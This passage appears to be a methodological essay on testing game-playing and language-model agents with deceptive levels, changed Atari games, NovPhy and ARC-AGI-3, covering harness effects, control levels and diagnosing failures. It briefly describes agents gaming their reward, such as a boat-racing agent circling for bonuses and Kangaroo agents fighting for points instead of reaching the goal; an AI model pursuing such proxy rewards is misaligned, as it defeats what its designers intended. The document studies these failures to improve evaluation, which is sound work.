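The right measure depends on whether an agent that takes the bait can still win. In SisterSaviour it can't, so counting wins is enough. In DeceptiCoins, both choices lead to a win and only the points differ, so the test has to compare scores.

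Win rates can be misleading in Invest. Stephenson and colleagues write that every play eventually ends in a loss, which would make the win rate uninformative. Bontrager and colleagues write that the player wins when time runs out, in which case the win rate would show only which agents avoided debt. A pass mark can also hide large differences in score. YBCriber, aStar and Return42 passed every play of Invest in 2018, when any investment without a loss was enough, but they averaged 11, 18 and 190 points under the 2019 rules.

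An agent may also have been built to optimize a different measure from the one the tester uses. The GVGAI competition ranks agents by wins first and uses points only to break ties. An agent that leaves WaferThinMints early through the exit gets the win, which counts most in the competition, but fails the test. The tester should tell the agent's designer, or the model itself, which result counts, or else choose levels where winning and scoring well require the same path.

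### What to look for in replays

A score can't show that an agent was waiting in a corner or running round the flowers too quickly, so the tester has to watch at least a few plays, including some that passed. In levels with random events, the tester should watch typical plays as well as the best and worst ones.

Watching hundreds of plays is impractical, but a program can extract the important events from a log. Li and colleagues did this for their language models by measuring how long each one kept walking into a wall. The longest streak averaged 137 steps in games the models lost and 14 in games they won. For deceptive levels, the log should record when the agent takes or refuses the bait: the first path it enters in DeceptiCoins, the number of mints it has eaten when the game ends, or the age of each flower it picks. A tester can then distinguish an agent that chose the dangerous route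 in DeceptiZelda and died there from one that never tried it, although both count as failures in the table of passes.

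## Testing whether success carries over to changed and unseen games

An agent that takes the far path in DeceptiCoins may have worked out that the near path shuts it in, or it may have learned only that going right scores well on this map. To find out which, the tester changes the level and runs the agent again.

Changing the coins from gold to blue should make no difference, because the far path is still better. An agent that now fails must have depended on the colour. Other changes require a new solution. If the tester removes the wall, the player can collect the near coins, then walk back and collect the far ones. An agent that learned to avoid nearby coins will miss the points from the near coins, so this change can expose a shortcut that the agent learned from the deceptive levels.

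The tester should decide beforehand whether a change is harmless or hidden. Only the agent's first attempt counts after a harmless change, but the agent needs several attempts after a hidden one, as in the novelty tasks.

Changes also differ in how much of the game they leave intact:

| Change | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New level from the same template | The rules, the objects and the way the trap works | DeceptiCoins with longer paths and other numbers of coins |
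| New template | The rules and the skill the level requires | Coins in a set of rooms joined by one-way doors |
| Changed rules | Most of the objects and the layout | DeceptiCoins without the closing wall |
| New game | At most the controls | A game whose rules and goal the player has to discover |

### New levels from a generator

An agent trained on a single level learns almost nothing about other levels of the same game. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* using A2C, the training method that Bontrager and colleagues later used on the deceptive games. They wrote level generators based on layout rules for four GVGAI games, each with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Some agents trained on one or four handmade levels, while others played a new generated level each time. In the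 progressive version, the difficulty rose after each win and fell after each loss, by 0.01 each time. The table gives average Zelda scores after 60 million training steps.

| Training levels | Handmade level 0 | Handmade level 4 | Hardest generated levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade level 0 | 6.97 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Handmade levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated, progressive difficulty | 2.67 | 0.96 | 4.28 |
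| None (random play) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Maximum possible score | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

Agents trained on level 0 nearly mastered it but did worse than random play on level 4. Those trained on generated levels did much better on new levels from the same generator, so variety reduced memorisation. It helped less on handmade levels. On level 4, which was new to both groups, agents trained on four handmade levels beat those trained on unlimited generated ones. This result comes from only one level, with four training runs per method, but it suggests that the number of training levels matters less than how closely they resemble the test.

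The gap was widest in Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers. Progressive training produced agents that won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the five handmade ones. One handmade level has a river in the starting row, where the generator never puts one, but this doesn't explain the failures on the other four, and Justesen and colleagues weren't sure of the reason. They warn that agents can overfit to a generator as well as to particular levels.

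Training agents on generated deceptive levels carries the same risk. In the greedy layout of Zafar and colleagues, for example, the dividing strip is always in row 3, and an agent could learn to rely on that. Levels from a second generator that builds the same trap with different layout rules would be a better test than more levels from the first.

### New templates and changed physics

Phy-Q, an Angry Birds test by Xue and colleagues, covers 15 physical scenarios and tests separately whether agents can handle new levels and new templates. For "local generalisation", an agent trains and is tested on levels from the same template, which differ only in details such as the objects' positions. For "broad generalisation", the test levels come from a different template for the same scenario. An agent might pass the local test by learning where to aim to roll a ball along one kind of platform, without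 learning anything about rolling that helps it elsewhere. *NovPhy* reports that learning agents still struggle with broad generalisation, and gives this as one reason for using the local version.

*NovPhy* then changes the rules by applying eight novelties to five of the Phy-Q scenarios (a single force, multiple forces, rolling, falling and sliding), which makes 40 combinations. For each combination, an agent trains on normal tasks and then plays 40 trials, returning to its initial state before each. A trial consists of 1 to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 with the novelty. The 47 human players had shorter trials, with 1 to 4 normal tasks and 4 novel ones.

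The table gives pass rates on the last 20 novel tasks of the trial for agents and the last two for people, after both have had time to adapt. One version of DQN stops learning after training, while the other, DQN Adapt, has an added component for adjusting to novelty. Eagle's Wing, one of the competition agents, follows handwritten strategies.

| Novelty | People | DQN, no further learning | DQN Adapt | Eagle's Wing |
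|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 65% | 79% | 40% |
| A fan blows objects to the right | 85% | 6% | 73% | 5% |
| An upward air current gets stronger | 78% | 7% | 56% | 8% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 75% | 30% |
| The slingshot is on the right | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity is reversed | 92% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| The air current pushes down | 78% | 7% | 45% | 9% |
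| A storm follows the first bird | 76% | 27% | 21% | 12% |

Averaged over the novelties, people passed 84% of these tasks, DQN Adapt 44% and the fixed DQN 15%. The fixed DQN did best by far when only a colour changed, the closest *NovPhy* comes to a harmless change. The other low scores are less surprising. The novel tasks need different solutions from the normal ones, so an agent that can't learn during the test has little chance, however well it understood the normal game.

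DQN Adapt passed slightly more of the magnetic tasks than people did, but it had 40 novel tasks to adapt to, compared with four for people. It also received a signal when the novelty began, whereas people had to notice it themselves. They did so correctly in 96% of trials, usually on the first novel task.

Scores were probably near zero under reversed gravity and with the slingshot on the right because the aiming tool was made for the normal game. The random agent, which picks its release points without the tool, passed 3% of the reversed-gravity tasks, more than any other agent. A tester could repeat the trials with a corrected tool to separate poor adaptation from the effect of the unsuitable tool.

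### Easier versions of Atari games

If an agent does worse on a harder version of a game, the added difficulty alone may explain it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making familiar Atari games easier, or by changing them in ways that should hardly matter. The games' source code is not public, so they altered the console's memory during play. In Pong, for example, they read the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, overwrote the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stood still. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

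They tested six standard algorithms on 32 variations of 17 games. The algorithms were DQN, three variants of it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), and PPO and IMPALA, which learn directly how often to take each action. Each agent had trained only on the original game, for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. Each played both versions 30 times. The table shows average scores before and after the change for three of the algorithms and for people. The averages use only the middle half of results so that a few extreme games count for less.

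| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
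| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. Crossing is trivial when the cars are stopped, but DQN never got across in a typical game. Overall, every algorithm's scores fell sharply on the variations. IMPALA held up best of the six and still averaged above expert human level, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

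A few changes helped the agents, so they did not always fail when a game looked different from training. In StarGunner, freezing the flying enemies raised DQN's score from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, presumably because still targets are easier to hit.

### How people did

The evidence that the variations were easier came from human players. Blüml and colleagues analysed data from 128 of the 160 people who completed the study. Each person played one of 15 games, practising the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then playing it for another 15 minutes and the variation for 15. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly on Ms Pac-Man.

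Because everyone played the variation last, some of the improvement may come from practice. Fatigue would instead lower scores, and Blüml and colleagues suggest it as one reason for the fall on Ms Pac-Man. A group that played the original game in all three periods would have shown how much scores change without any variation. Practice is unlikely to explain the largest gains, such as the fivefold rise in Kangaroo, but it could explain a rise from 8 to 10 in Breakout.

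The comparison with agents uses relative changes. If *M* is a player's score and *R* the score of random play on the same version, then:

change = [(*M* − *R* on the variation) − (*M* − *R* on the original)] / |*M* − *R* on the original|

In Pong, random play scores −20.6 on both the original and changed versions. DQN's margin above random falls 86%, from 39.6 points to 5.6, while people's margin rises 55%, from 5.4 points to 8.4. After the change, DQN loses by 15 points and people lose by 12, so they play almost equally badly. The study shows that DQN loses most of its skill and people keep theirs, though people had much less to begin with.

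For Boxing, the formula gives an improvement of about 53%, even though people scored below random play on both the original (−2.75) and the variation (−0.93). A tester should publish raw scores next to relative changes, as Blüml and colleagues do, and leave out games the human players never learned to play.

### From falling scores to shortcuts

The argument that an agent relied on a shortcut starts from people's scores, which confirm that the variation requires no skill that the original did not. An agent that had learned those skills would therefore keep its score. If its score collapses, it must have relied on something else that the variation removed.

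Pong is the best example because the researchers knew which cue to remove. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the paddle. Earlier work had found agents doing this. Researchers often inspect a network by mapping the parts of the screen that most affect its choice. Here the map had been misleading, because it highlighted the ball and both paddles, much as it would for an agent that played properly. Stopping the opponent's paddle breaks its link to the ball and leaves the ball as easy to see as before. The changed game works much like a deceptive level, with the original game as the control.

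Other variations change more than a suspected cue. An agent in Seaquest earns points by shooting enemies, so in the version without enemies it has to earn them another way. It may never have learned another way, because shooting earned enough points. Blüml and colleagues describe a similar problem in Kangaroo, where the aim is to reach the baby kangaroo but agents tend to fight instead. This is a limit on what the agents learned, and it resembles the pursuit of a proxy goal in CoinRun. But the agents were trained to score points, and fighting scored points in the original game.

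Colour changes may be unfair to the agent. PPO's input was a greyscale picture of 84 by 84 pixels, so it received a new colour only as a new brightness. People saw the game in colour and could easily find a red paddle, but the paddle may not have stood out in the agent's input. The tester should look at the changed level in exactly the form the agent receives.

Tests of agents that receive objects instead of raw pictures help show why agents fail on changed games. One version of PPO, which saw each object only as a plain shape on an empty background, scored 259 on ordinary Breakout and 256 with the red paddle and ball, so the colour had caused the ordinary agent's failure. Its Pong score fell only from 19 to 12 against the still opponent. But its Kangaroo score fell from 8,425 to 0 when the enemies were removed, which suggests that a better view of the objects doesn't change what an agent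 has learned to do with them. The most robust of these agents, SCoBots, uses decision trees over the relations between objects, and its overall loss was about 20%.

Blüml and colleagues expect developers to start fitting their agents to the published variations. A tester can keep some variations private or generate new ones for each test.

### Games that no agent has seen

A changed version of Pong is still recognisably Pong, but agents can also be tested on entirely new games. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests of general intelligence, released a test made up of such games. According to the Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its own studio designed them. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours, using a few keys, an undo key or clicks on a cell, depending on the game. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the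 goal. Each game has at least six levels, beginning with an easy one that introduces the controls.

The designers tried to prevent success without understanding by excluding letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and by avoiding similarities with existing video games. To check that two of their own games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If the separate programs had 300 and 500 lines, a joint program of 400 lines or fewer would suggest that the games were too similar. This check would also suit templates for deceptive levels, because levels that look different can share a solution. For example, a short program that always walks to the larger pile of coins solves every DeceptiCoins layout.

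The designers also ran random players on every game, first for up to 50,000 steps and then for a million. They required that the random players beat no level after the first in the longer run. Outside testers then played the games to check that people could solve them, usually within a few minutes.

Memorisation was a particular worry because the Foundation had seen signs of it on its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor its colour code. The Foundation concluded that the model's training data probably contained many such puzzles. It now argues that private test games should differ in kind from the public ones. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games that the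 organisers use for official scores, and 55 private games for a competition.

The score compares how many actions an agent takes with how many people take when playing for the first time. According to *VISTA* (2026), matching the human count earns full credit for a level, beating it earns up to 115%, and leaving the level unfinished earns nothing. Later levels count for more. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit. An agent that finished every level in ten times the human number of actions would score 1%, so a low score can result from very slow play as well as from unfinished levels.

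### One model, two scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly in 2026. The best frontier model at the March release scored 0.50%, according to the Foundation's April rescoring. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model also scored 99.9% on the same day with a custom adapter.

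The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the program that connects a language model to a game. It shows the model each new screen, carries out the model's chosen action and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still use. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model using the Standard harness carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

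Nothing in that description gives the model information about the games, so the gap suggests that many of its losses on the Standard harness came from losing track of what it had already worked out rather than failing to work it out. Those losses need not mean that it failed many levels. Because of the quadratic penalty, an agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than people would also score about 63%.

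TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The runs at the lowest setting had so little reasoning to preserve that most of their gain probably came from keeping a better record of play.

TNW's title overstates the harness's effect, though, because the model mattered too. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, so the new model did much better on the same harness. Many reports compared that 7.8% with the new model's 99.9%, which combines the effects of the model and the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol also gained from a better harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the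 leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and long conversations were condensed.

The harness is part of the agent being tested, because it determines whether a language model has a record of its earlier moves. Without that record, the model could not learn that a banker in Invest had repaid it, because it would have no information about the investment when the points arrived. Its failure would look as if it came from avoiding short-term losses. Running the same levels with and without the record would distinguish between the two explanations.

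Other groups have built their own harnesses. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize to a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Strands Agents, which develops agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its harness, compared with the official 30.16%. The two scores are comparable only if they come from the same games, and outside groups generally have only the public ones. *VISTA*, from October, also uses the 25 public games, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as its models.

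The way a game is presented can affect results as much as the record of play. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, which replace the grids with short strings of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. Part of the original difficulty therefore seems to come from reading the grid. The evidence is limited because some of the puzzles are spatial and the text versions could not reproduce them exactly.

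### Unseen games without traps

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can learn an unfamiliar game efficiently, but not how it would respond to bait. Under the benchmark's design principles, games should be new and solvable and combine several ideas, but they don't need to include a feature that misleads a particular heuristic, or come with a matching level without that feature. Li and colleagues ran a language model on the original deceptive games, but they counted wins, which an agent can often get by taking the bait.

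The undo key also makes some traps harmless. If DeceptiCoins had one, a player could step into the near path, see the wall close and take the move back, losing two actions. A tester who wanted to build a greed trap in the style of ARC-AGI-3 would have to leave out the undo key or delay the bad consequence until undoing it took many moves. The player would also need a fair chance to learn beforehand that the wall closes, perhaps on an earlier level where being shut in does no harm.

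## Deciding what a failure or a pass shows

An agent that relies on the heuristic a deceptive level attacks would fail that level, but an agent can also fail it for other reasons. A failure alone therefore doesn't show that the agent relies on the heuristic.

A control level makes the inference much stronger. Suppose an agent following the heuristic fails a deceptive level 95% of the time, and an agent with some other weakness fails it 40% of the time. If the tester initially considers the two equally likely, one failure raises the probability that the agent follows the heuristic to only 70%. Now suppose the agent also passes the control level. An agent following the heuristic might fail the deceptive level and pass the control 85% of the time, while an agent with another weakness might do so only 10% of the time, because most other weaknesses affect both levels. The probability that the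 agent follows the heuristic is then 89%.

A tester can also compare the agent, level by level, with a simple program that only follows the heuristic. If each passes 60% of a mixed set of levels and their results are unrelated, they will agree on about 52% of the levels by chance. Agreement on 90% would be 38 points above chance, out of a possible 48. Some of that agreement may come from levels that are easy or hard for any player, so the set should contain deceptive and control levels of similar size.

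### What an agent knows and what it does

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does. Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a support. They drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. An agent may likewise fail a level for reasons unrelated to the skill the tester wants to measure.

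An agent may fail because it had too little time to search. Giving it more time is one way to check, though this often improves results less than one might expect. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe a study by Nelson that gave Monte Carlo tree search up to 30 times its usual budget on GVGAI games. Its results improved only slightly, mostly because it lost less often rather than won more. They also describe a way to log which move an agent favours during its search and how much of the budget it uses before settling. If an agent settles on the near path in DeceptiCoins after a tenth of its budget, lack of time is unlikely to be the cause.

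For a planning agent, "too little time" and "a greedy heuristic" can describe the same fault. An agent that only has time to look five steps ahead treats the coins within those steps as a guide to the rest of the level. Passing with more time therefore doesn't show that the agent avoids the heuristic at the normal time limit.

An agent may also fail because it lacks information. In WaferThinMints, a new player can't learn from the first nine mints that the tenth is fatal. Bontrager and colleagues connect this with the problem of induction, discussed by David Hume and Bertrand Russell, which is that past cases can't guarantee the next one. A player who dies from the tenth mint on a first attempt has not necessarily reasoned badly. To rule out missing information as the cause, the tester can state the rule, or demonstrate it on an earlier level, and run the agent again. If the agent still eats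 the tenth mint, it did not use the information it had.

An agent may also be unable to make out the information it receives. The fullness bar in WaferThinMints is small, and the agents Bontrager and colleagues trained saw the screen through a set-up designed for Atari games, which normally shrinks the picture and removes its colour. A tester could enlarge the bar, or supply the number of mints eaten as a separate input, and retrain the agent. If it then stopped at nine mints, poor perception probably caused the earlier failure.

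Training is harder to separate from the heuristic. Firestone describes image-recognition networks that labelled a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant. When researchers trained networks on pictures whose texture gave no clue to the category, the networks relied on shape. Such networks could therefore learn to use shape, but ordinary training had not required it. A tester could try something similar with DeceptiCoins by closing the near path until the agent reliably collects the far coins, then opening it and continuing the training. If the agent learns to prefer the far path, the earlier agent probably lacked experience of the far coins. That would explain how the earlier agent acquired its shortcut, but would not show that it had none.

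Asking the player for a reason is not a reliable check. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (Buckner, 2021) describes experiments in which people choose an option and, after a distraction, receive a different one. Most readily justify a choice they never made. A language model's explanation of why it took a path needs at least as much caution.

### Whether taking the exit is a mistake

An agent may also fail because it pursues a different goal from the one the tester scores. Anderson and colleagues usually count only a high-scoring path as rational, but they took their agents from the GVGAI competitions, which put wins before points and, according to Perez-Liebana and colleagues, break any remaining ties by the length of the game.

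This ranking does not justify leaving the second level of WaferThinMints early. If two entries win every play, they tie on wins and the score decides, so an entry that leaves with nine mints ranks above one that leaves with two. Leaving early would make sense only if eating more mints put the win at risk, but the 2018 level has no enemies, and a planning agent can foresee the fatal mint. Anderson and colleagues' rational path is therefore also the best path under the competition's rules.

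An agent might still leave early because its own formula gives every win the same value. Or it might count points properly but look too few steps ahead to find a plan that collects nine mints and reaches the exit. Anderson and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these two causes.

DeceptiZelda is different because the high-scoring route runs through a dangerous corridor. On the first level, the easy exit gives two points, while an agent that survives the corridor with probability *p* averages about 10*p* points there, ignoring any points for killing spiders. The corridor therefore has the higher average score whenever *p* is above 20%. In the competition, however, an entry that survives the corridor 95% of the time ranks below one that always wins through the easy exit, even though it averages nearly five times as many points. For any survival rate between 20% and 100%, the better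 route depends on whether the agent is meant to maximise points or rank well in the competition.

Anderson and colleagues count the safe choice in DeceptiZelda as a failure, so the very low pass rates may partly reflect sensible play by agents with a different goal. Butterflies has a similar problem, because a player who lets the cocoons open risks losing the last cocoon. SisterSaviour avoids this problem because only a player who rescues the hostages can win.

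A tester can check this by closing the easy exit and measuring how often the agent gets through the corridor. If it survives every time, avoiding the corridor was a mistake under either goal. If it survives 60% of the time, avoiding it was right for the competition but wrong for points. A tester with access to the agent's code can also lower the value the agent gives to a win and see whether its choice changes.

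### Passing by accident

A pass is ambiguous too. The GVGAI greedy search agent passed the first level of DeceptiCoins, a greed trap, in all 20 plays, but failed every play of the second and third levels. It may have looked far enough ahead to handle the first level's small map, or it may have favoured the right-hand path, which is the better one on that level. In the 2019 version, the better path is on the right in all three levels. Greedy search matched the best score on the smallest of these and did worse as the maps grew, which fits limited lookahead better than a fixed preference for one side.

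A mirror image of the level would test this directly. An agent that always goes right would pass the original and fail the mirror image, while one that compares the coins would pass both. An agent that chooses a path at random would pass each about half the time, so a single pass on a level with two paths is very weak evidence.

A slow agent can also pass Flower without understanding the value of waiting. Suppose a flower takes 60 ticks to mature, and an agent wanders so much that it returns to each flower every 60 ticks. Its score will equal that of a player who waits on purpose. If the tester doubles the growing time to 120 ticks, the player who waits will still pick fully grown flowers, while the wandering agent will still return after 60 ticks and pick them too early.

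### Training on deceptive levels

Once developers train agents on deceptive levels, passing similar levels becomes weaker evidence, because agents can learn to refuse the first coins as a shortcut. Control levels, where the near path is better, would expose this shortcut, but new levels from the DeceptiCoins template would not.

An agent that handles both kinds of level may still have learned only how to compare two piles of coins. To find out whether it has learned anything broader, the tester has to keep whole categories of deception out of training. For example, the agent could train on levels such as DeceptiCoins, where taking an early reward closes off a larger one, and then play levels such as Invest, where the player must give up points before gaining more. If it passes new DeceptiCoins levels but fails Invest, it has probably learned to handle only one kind of deception.

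The tester should divide the categories by the assumption they target rather than by their published names. DeceptiCoins and the non-greedy levels in Angry Birds, for example, look very different but target the same assumption. An agent that trains on one and passes the other has transferred a skill to a new game, which is a useful result, but it has not met a new kind of trap. With enough categories, the tester can train several agents, omitting a different category each time. Developers must not use the omitted category to choose between versions of an agent, since that would indirectly fit the agent to the test.

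Blüml and colleagues argue for reserving variations of Atari games for testing, for similar reasons. They believe that an agent that trains only on the original game and then solves enough variations has probably learned the intended goal. This argument fails if the agent also trains on the variations.

### Fair comparisons with people

Testers often treat human players' success as evidence that a level is reasonable, and that success makes an agent's failure look worse. Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between humans and agents fairer.

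One mistake in interpreting a result is to assume that game-playing programs have human limitations. They may see the whole map at once, calculate very quickly and react faster than any person, so a strategy that looks strange to a human expert may be a sensible use of these advantages.

Another approach is to test people under the machine's limitations. Some image-recognition networks confidently label abstract patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which seems absurd to a person. But the networks can only choose labels from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose among labels from that list, their choices matched the network's more often than chance. Similarly, for the Atari games whose objects change colour, a tester could show people the small grey pictures that the agents receive and see whether the change confuses them too.

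The remaining way is to fit the task to each kind of player. In one study, people's accuracy at recognising objects in small pieces of a photograph dropped suddenly when the pieces reached a critical size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually, which seemed to reveal a basic difference between networks and people. But the researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. When another team chose pieces to suit a network, its accuracy also dropped suddenly.

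Human players have an advantage over agents on most deceptive levels, because researchers designed those levels to exploit weaknesses in programs. Anderson and colleagues note that people have many biases too, and suggest studying the ones that affect play. A fairer comparison would also have people and agents play levels designed to deceive people. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) covers the human side of such comparisons, which can be as careless as the machine side.

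Some failures still suggest a missing competence after these checks. Firestone's example is a task in which a network must decide whether two simple shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on tasks of this kind, and all of them did little or no better than guessing. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Both had the same two answers to choose from, and the pictures did not obviously favour people. Firestone concludes that these networks probably lacked the competence, though a more accommodating test could still show that they had it. A failure on a deceptive level supports a similar conclusion only after the same kinds of checks.

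### Specific failures and general reasoning

Anderson and colleagues' results give a reason not to infer that an agent does not reason from the fact that it lacks a particular competence. The researchers say they could build a game to defeat any of the agents they tested, and that it seems possible to choose a set of games that would put any given agent last. If so, an agent's rank on deceptive levels depends heavily on which levels were chosen, and a low rank can't measure general ability.

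The argument that sophisticated agents can be easier to deceive is another reason to be careful about what a failure shows. An agent that eats the tenth mint because it has learned a general rule has an ability that a simple move-by-move planner lacks and that is useful in most games. The argument doesn't cover every advanced agent, since one that learned rules and checked them against the simulator would pass.

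Blüml and colleagues claim in their paper's title that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning are not even close to human intelligence, and they describe the gap as persistent. In a footnote, they define intelligence as the ability to adapt to simplified tasks that people handle easily and these agents systematically fail to handle. That definition already includes the agents' failure. The experiments support the narrower claim that several standard algorithms, each trained on a single game, often fail on easier versions of that game.

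One reply is that critics compare machines with an idealised picture of people, a bias Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". He discusses an agent that looked foolish because it went round in circles collecting bonuses in a boat-racing game and never finished the race. People do much the same. Players of *Fallout 4* found that they could gain experience points by repeatedly building and dismantling copper statues, and some did this for twelve hours. Nobody concludes that these players can't reason. Game designers respond to such behaviour by changing the rewards.

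This defence works when the agent gains by the measure it was given, as the boat did, and as the Kangaroo agents did when they fought enemies for points instead of reaching the baby. It does not fit DeceptiCoins, where an agent that takes the near path does badly by its own measure. People make that kind of mistake too. Bontrager and colleagues compare Flower to an experiment in which four-year-olds could get a second marshmallow by not eating the first straight away. Some of the children found it hard to wait, even though four-year-olds can reason. Blüml and colleagues suggest that their human players may have done worse in the new Ms Pac-Man maze because they had learned a safe route through the old one.

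People also bring knowledge that the agents had no chance to acquire. Someone playing Freeway knows what a stopped car is, but the agents had seen only Freeway with moving cars. Blüml and colleagues avoided recruiting professional players, who might be good at any video game, but even their ordinary players had a lifetime of experience with objects and obstacles. The researchers largely accept that such knowledge matters, since they recommend building human-like assumptions about objects and causes into agents.

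The reply about human biases shows that a failure doesn't prove that an agent lacks reasoning, but it doesn't show that the agents reason well. Buckner sets aside the objection that what networks learn transfers poorly to very different tasks, treating it as an open question. Someone who needs an agent to cope with changes has little reason to care whether it fails for lack of reasoning or lack of experience.

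Part of the dispute arises because people define a competence in different ways. Buckner warns that they can then mistake a difference in values for a disagreement about facts, especially when they ask whether learning is "real" or "genuine". A tester can avoid this by stating the competence as a prediction, such as "the agent will take the path with more coins whenever both paths fit within its lookahead, whichever side they are on".

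### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a planning agent looks ten steps ahead and has an accurate simulator. It plays a made-up version of WaferThinMints with twelve mints. Two lie in a corridor that leads to the exit, six steps from the start, and the rest are in a side room. Eating nine mints and then leaving takes 30 steps, and even eating three and leaving takes 13. In 20 plays, the agent always leaves with two points. There are three plausible explanations:

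- **Short lookahead.** The agent prefers wins with more points, but the best win it can find within ten steps has only two.
- **A different goal.** The agent gives every win the same value, so it takes the nearest one.
- **A false rule.** The agent once died from a tenth mint and now avoids every mint it can walk round, without checking the simulator.

The tester makes two control levels. One is the same map without the exit, with the next mint always within ten steps. The other is a small map with the exit six steps away and a single mint just off the path, so that eating it and leaving takes eight steps.

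| Explanation | Original level | Same map without the exit | Small map with one mint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lookahead | Leaves with two | Eats nine | Eats the mint and leaves |
| A different goal | Leaves with two | Eats nine | Leaves without the mint |
| A false rule | Leaves with two | Eats few or none | Leaves without the mint |

Suppose the agent eats nine mints in every play without the exit, and leaves the small map without the mint in 19 plays out of 20. Only the explanation that the agent has a different goal fits these results. To confirm this, the tester changes the agent's formula so that points still count after a win. The agent now eats the mint on the small map, but it still leaves the original level with two points, because the 30-step plan is beyond its lookahead. When the tester also extends the lookahead to 30 steps and allows enough time to search that far, the agent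 leaves with nine points. The agent had two faults, and correcting either one alone would not have changed its result on the original level.

None of the three explanations would have fit if the agent had eaten few mints on the map without the exit but had eaten the one on the small map. The tester would then have needed a new explanation, perhaps that the agent had trouble finding its way into the side room.
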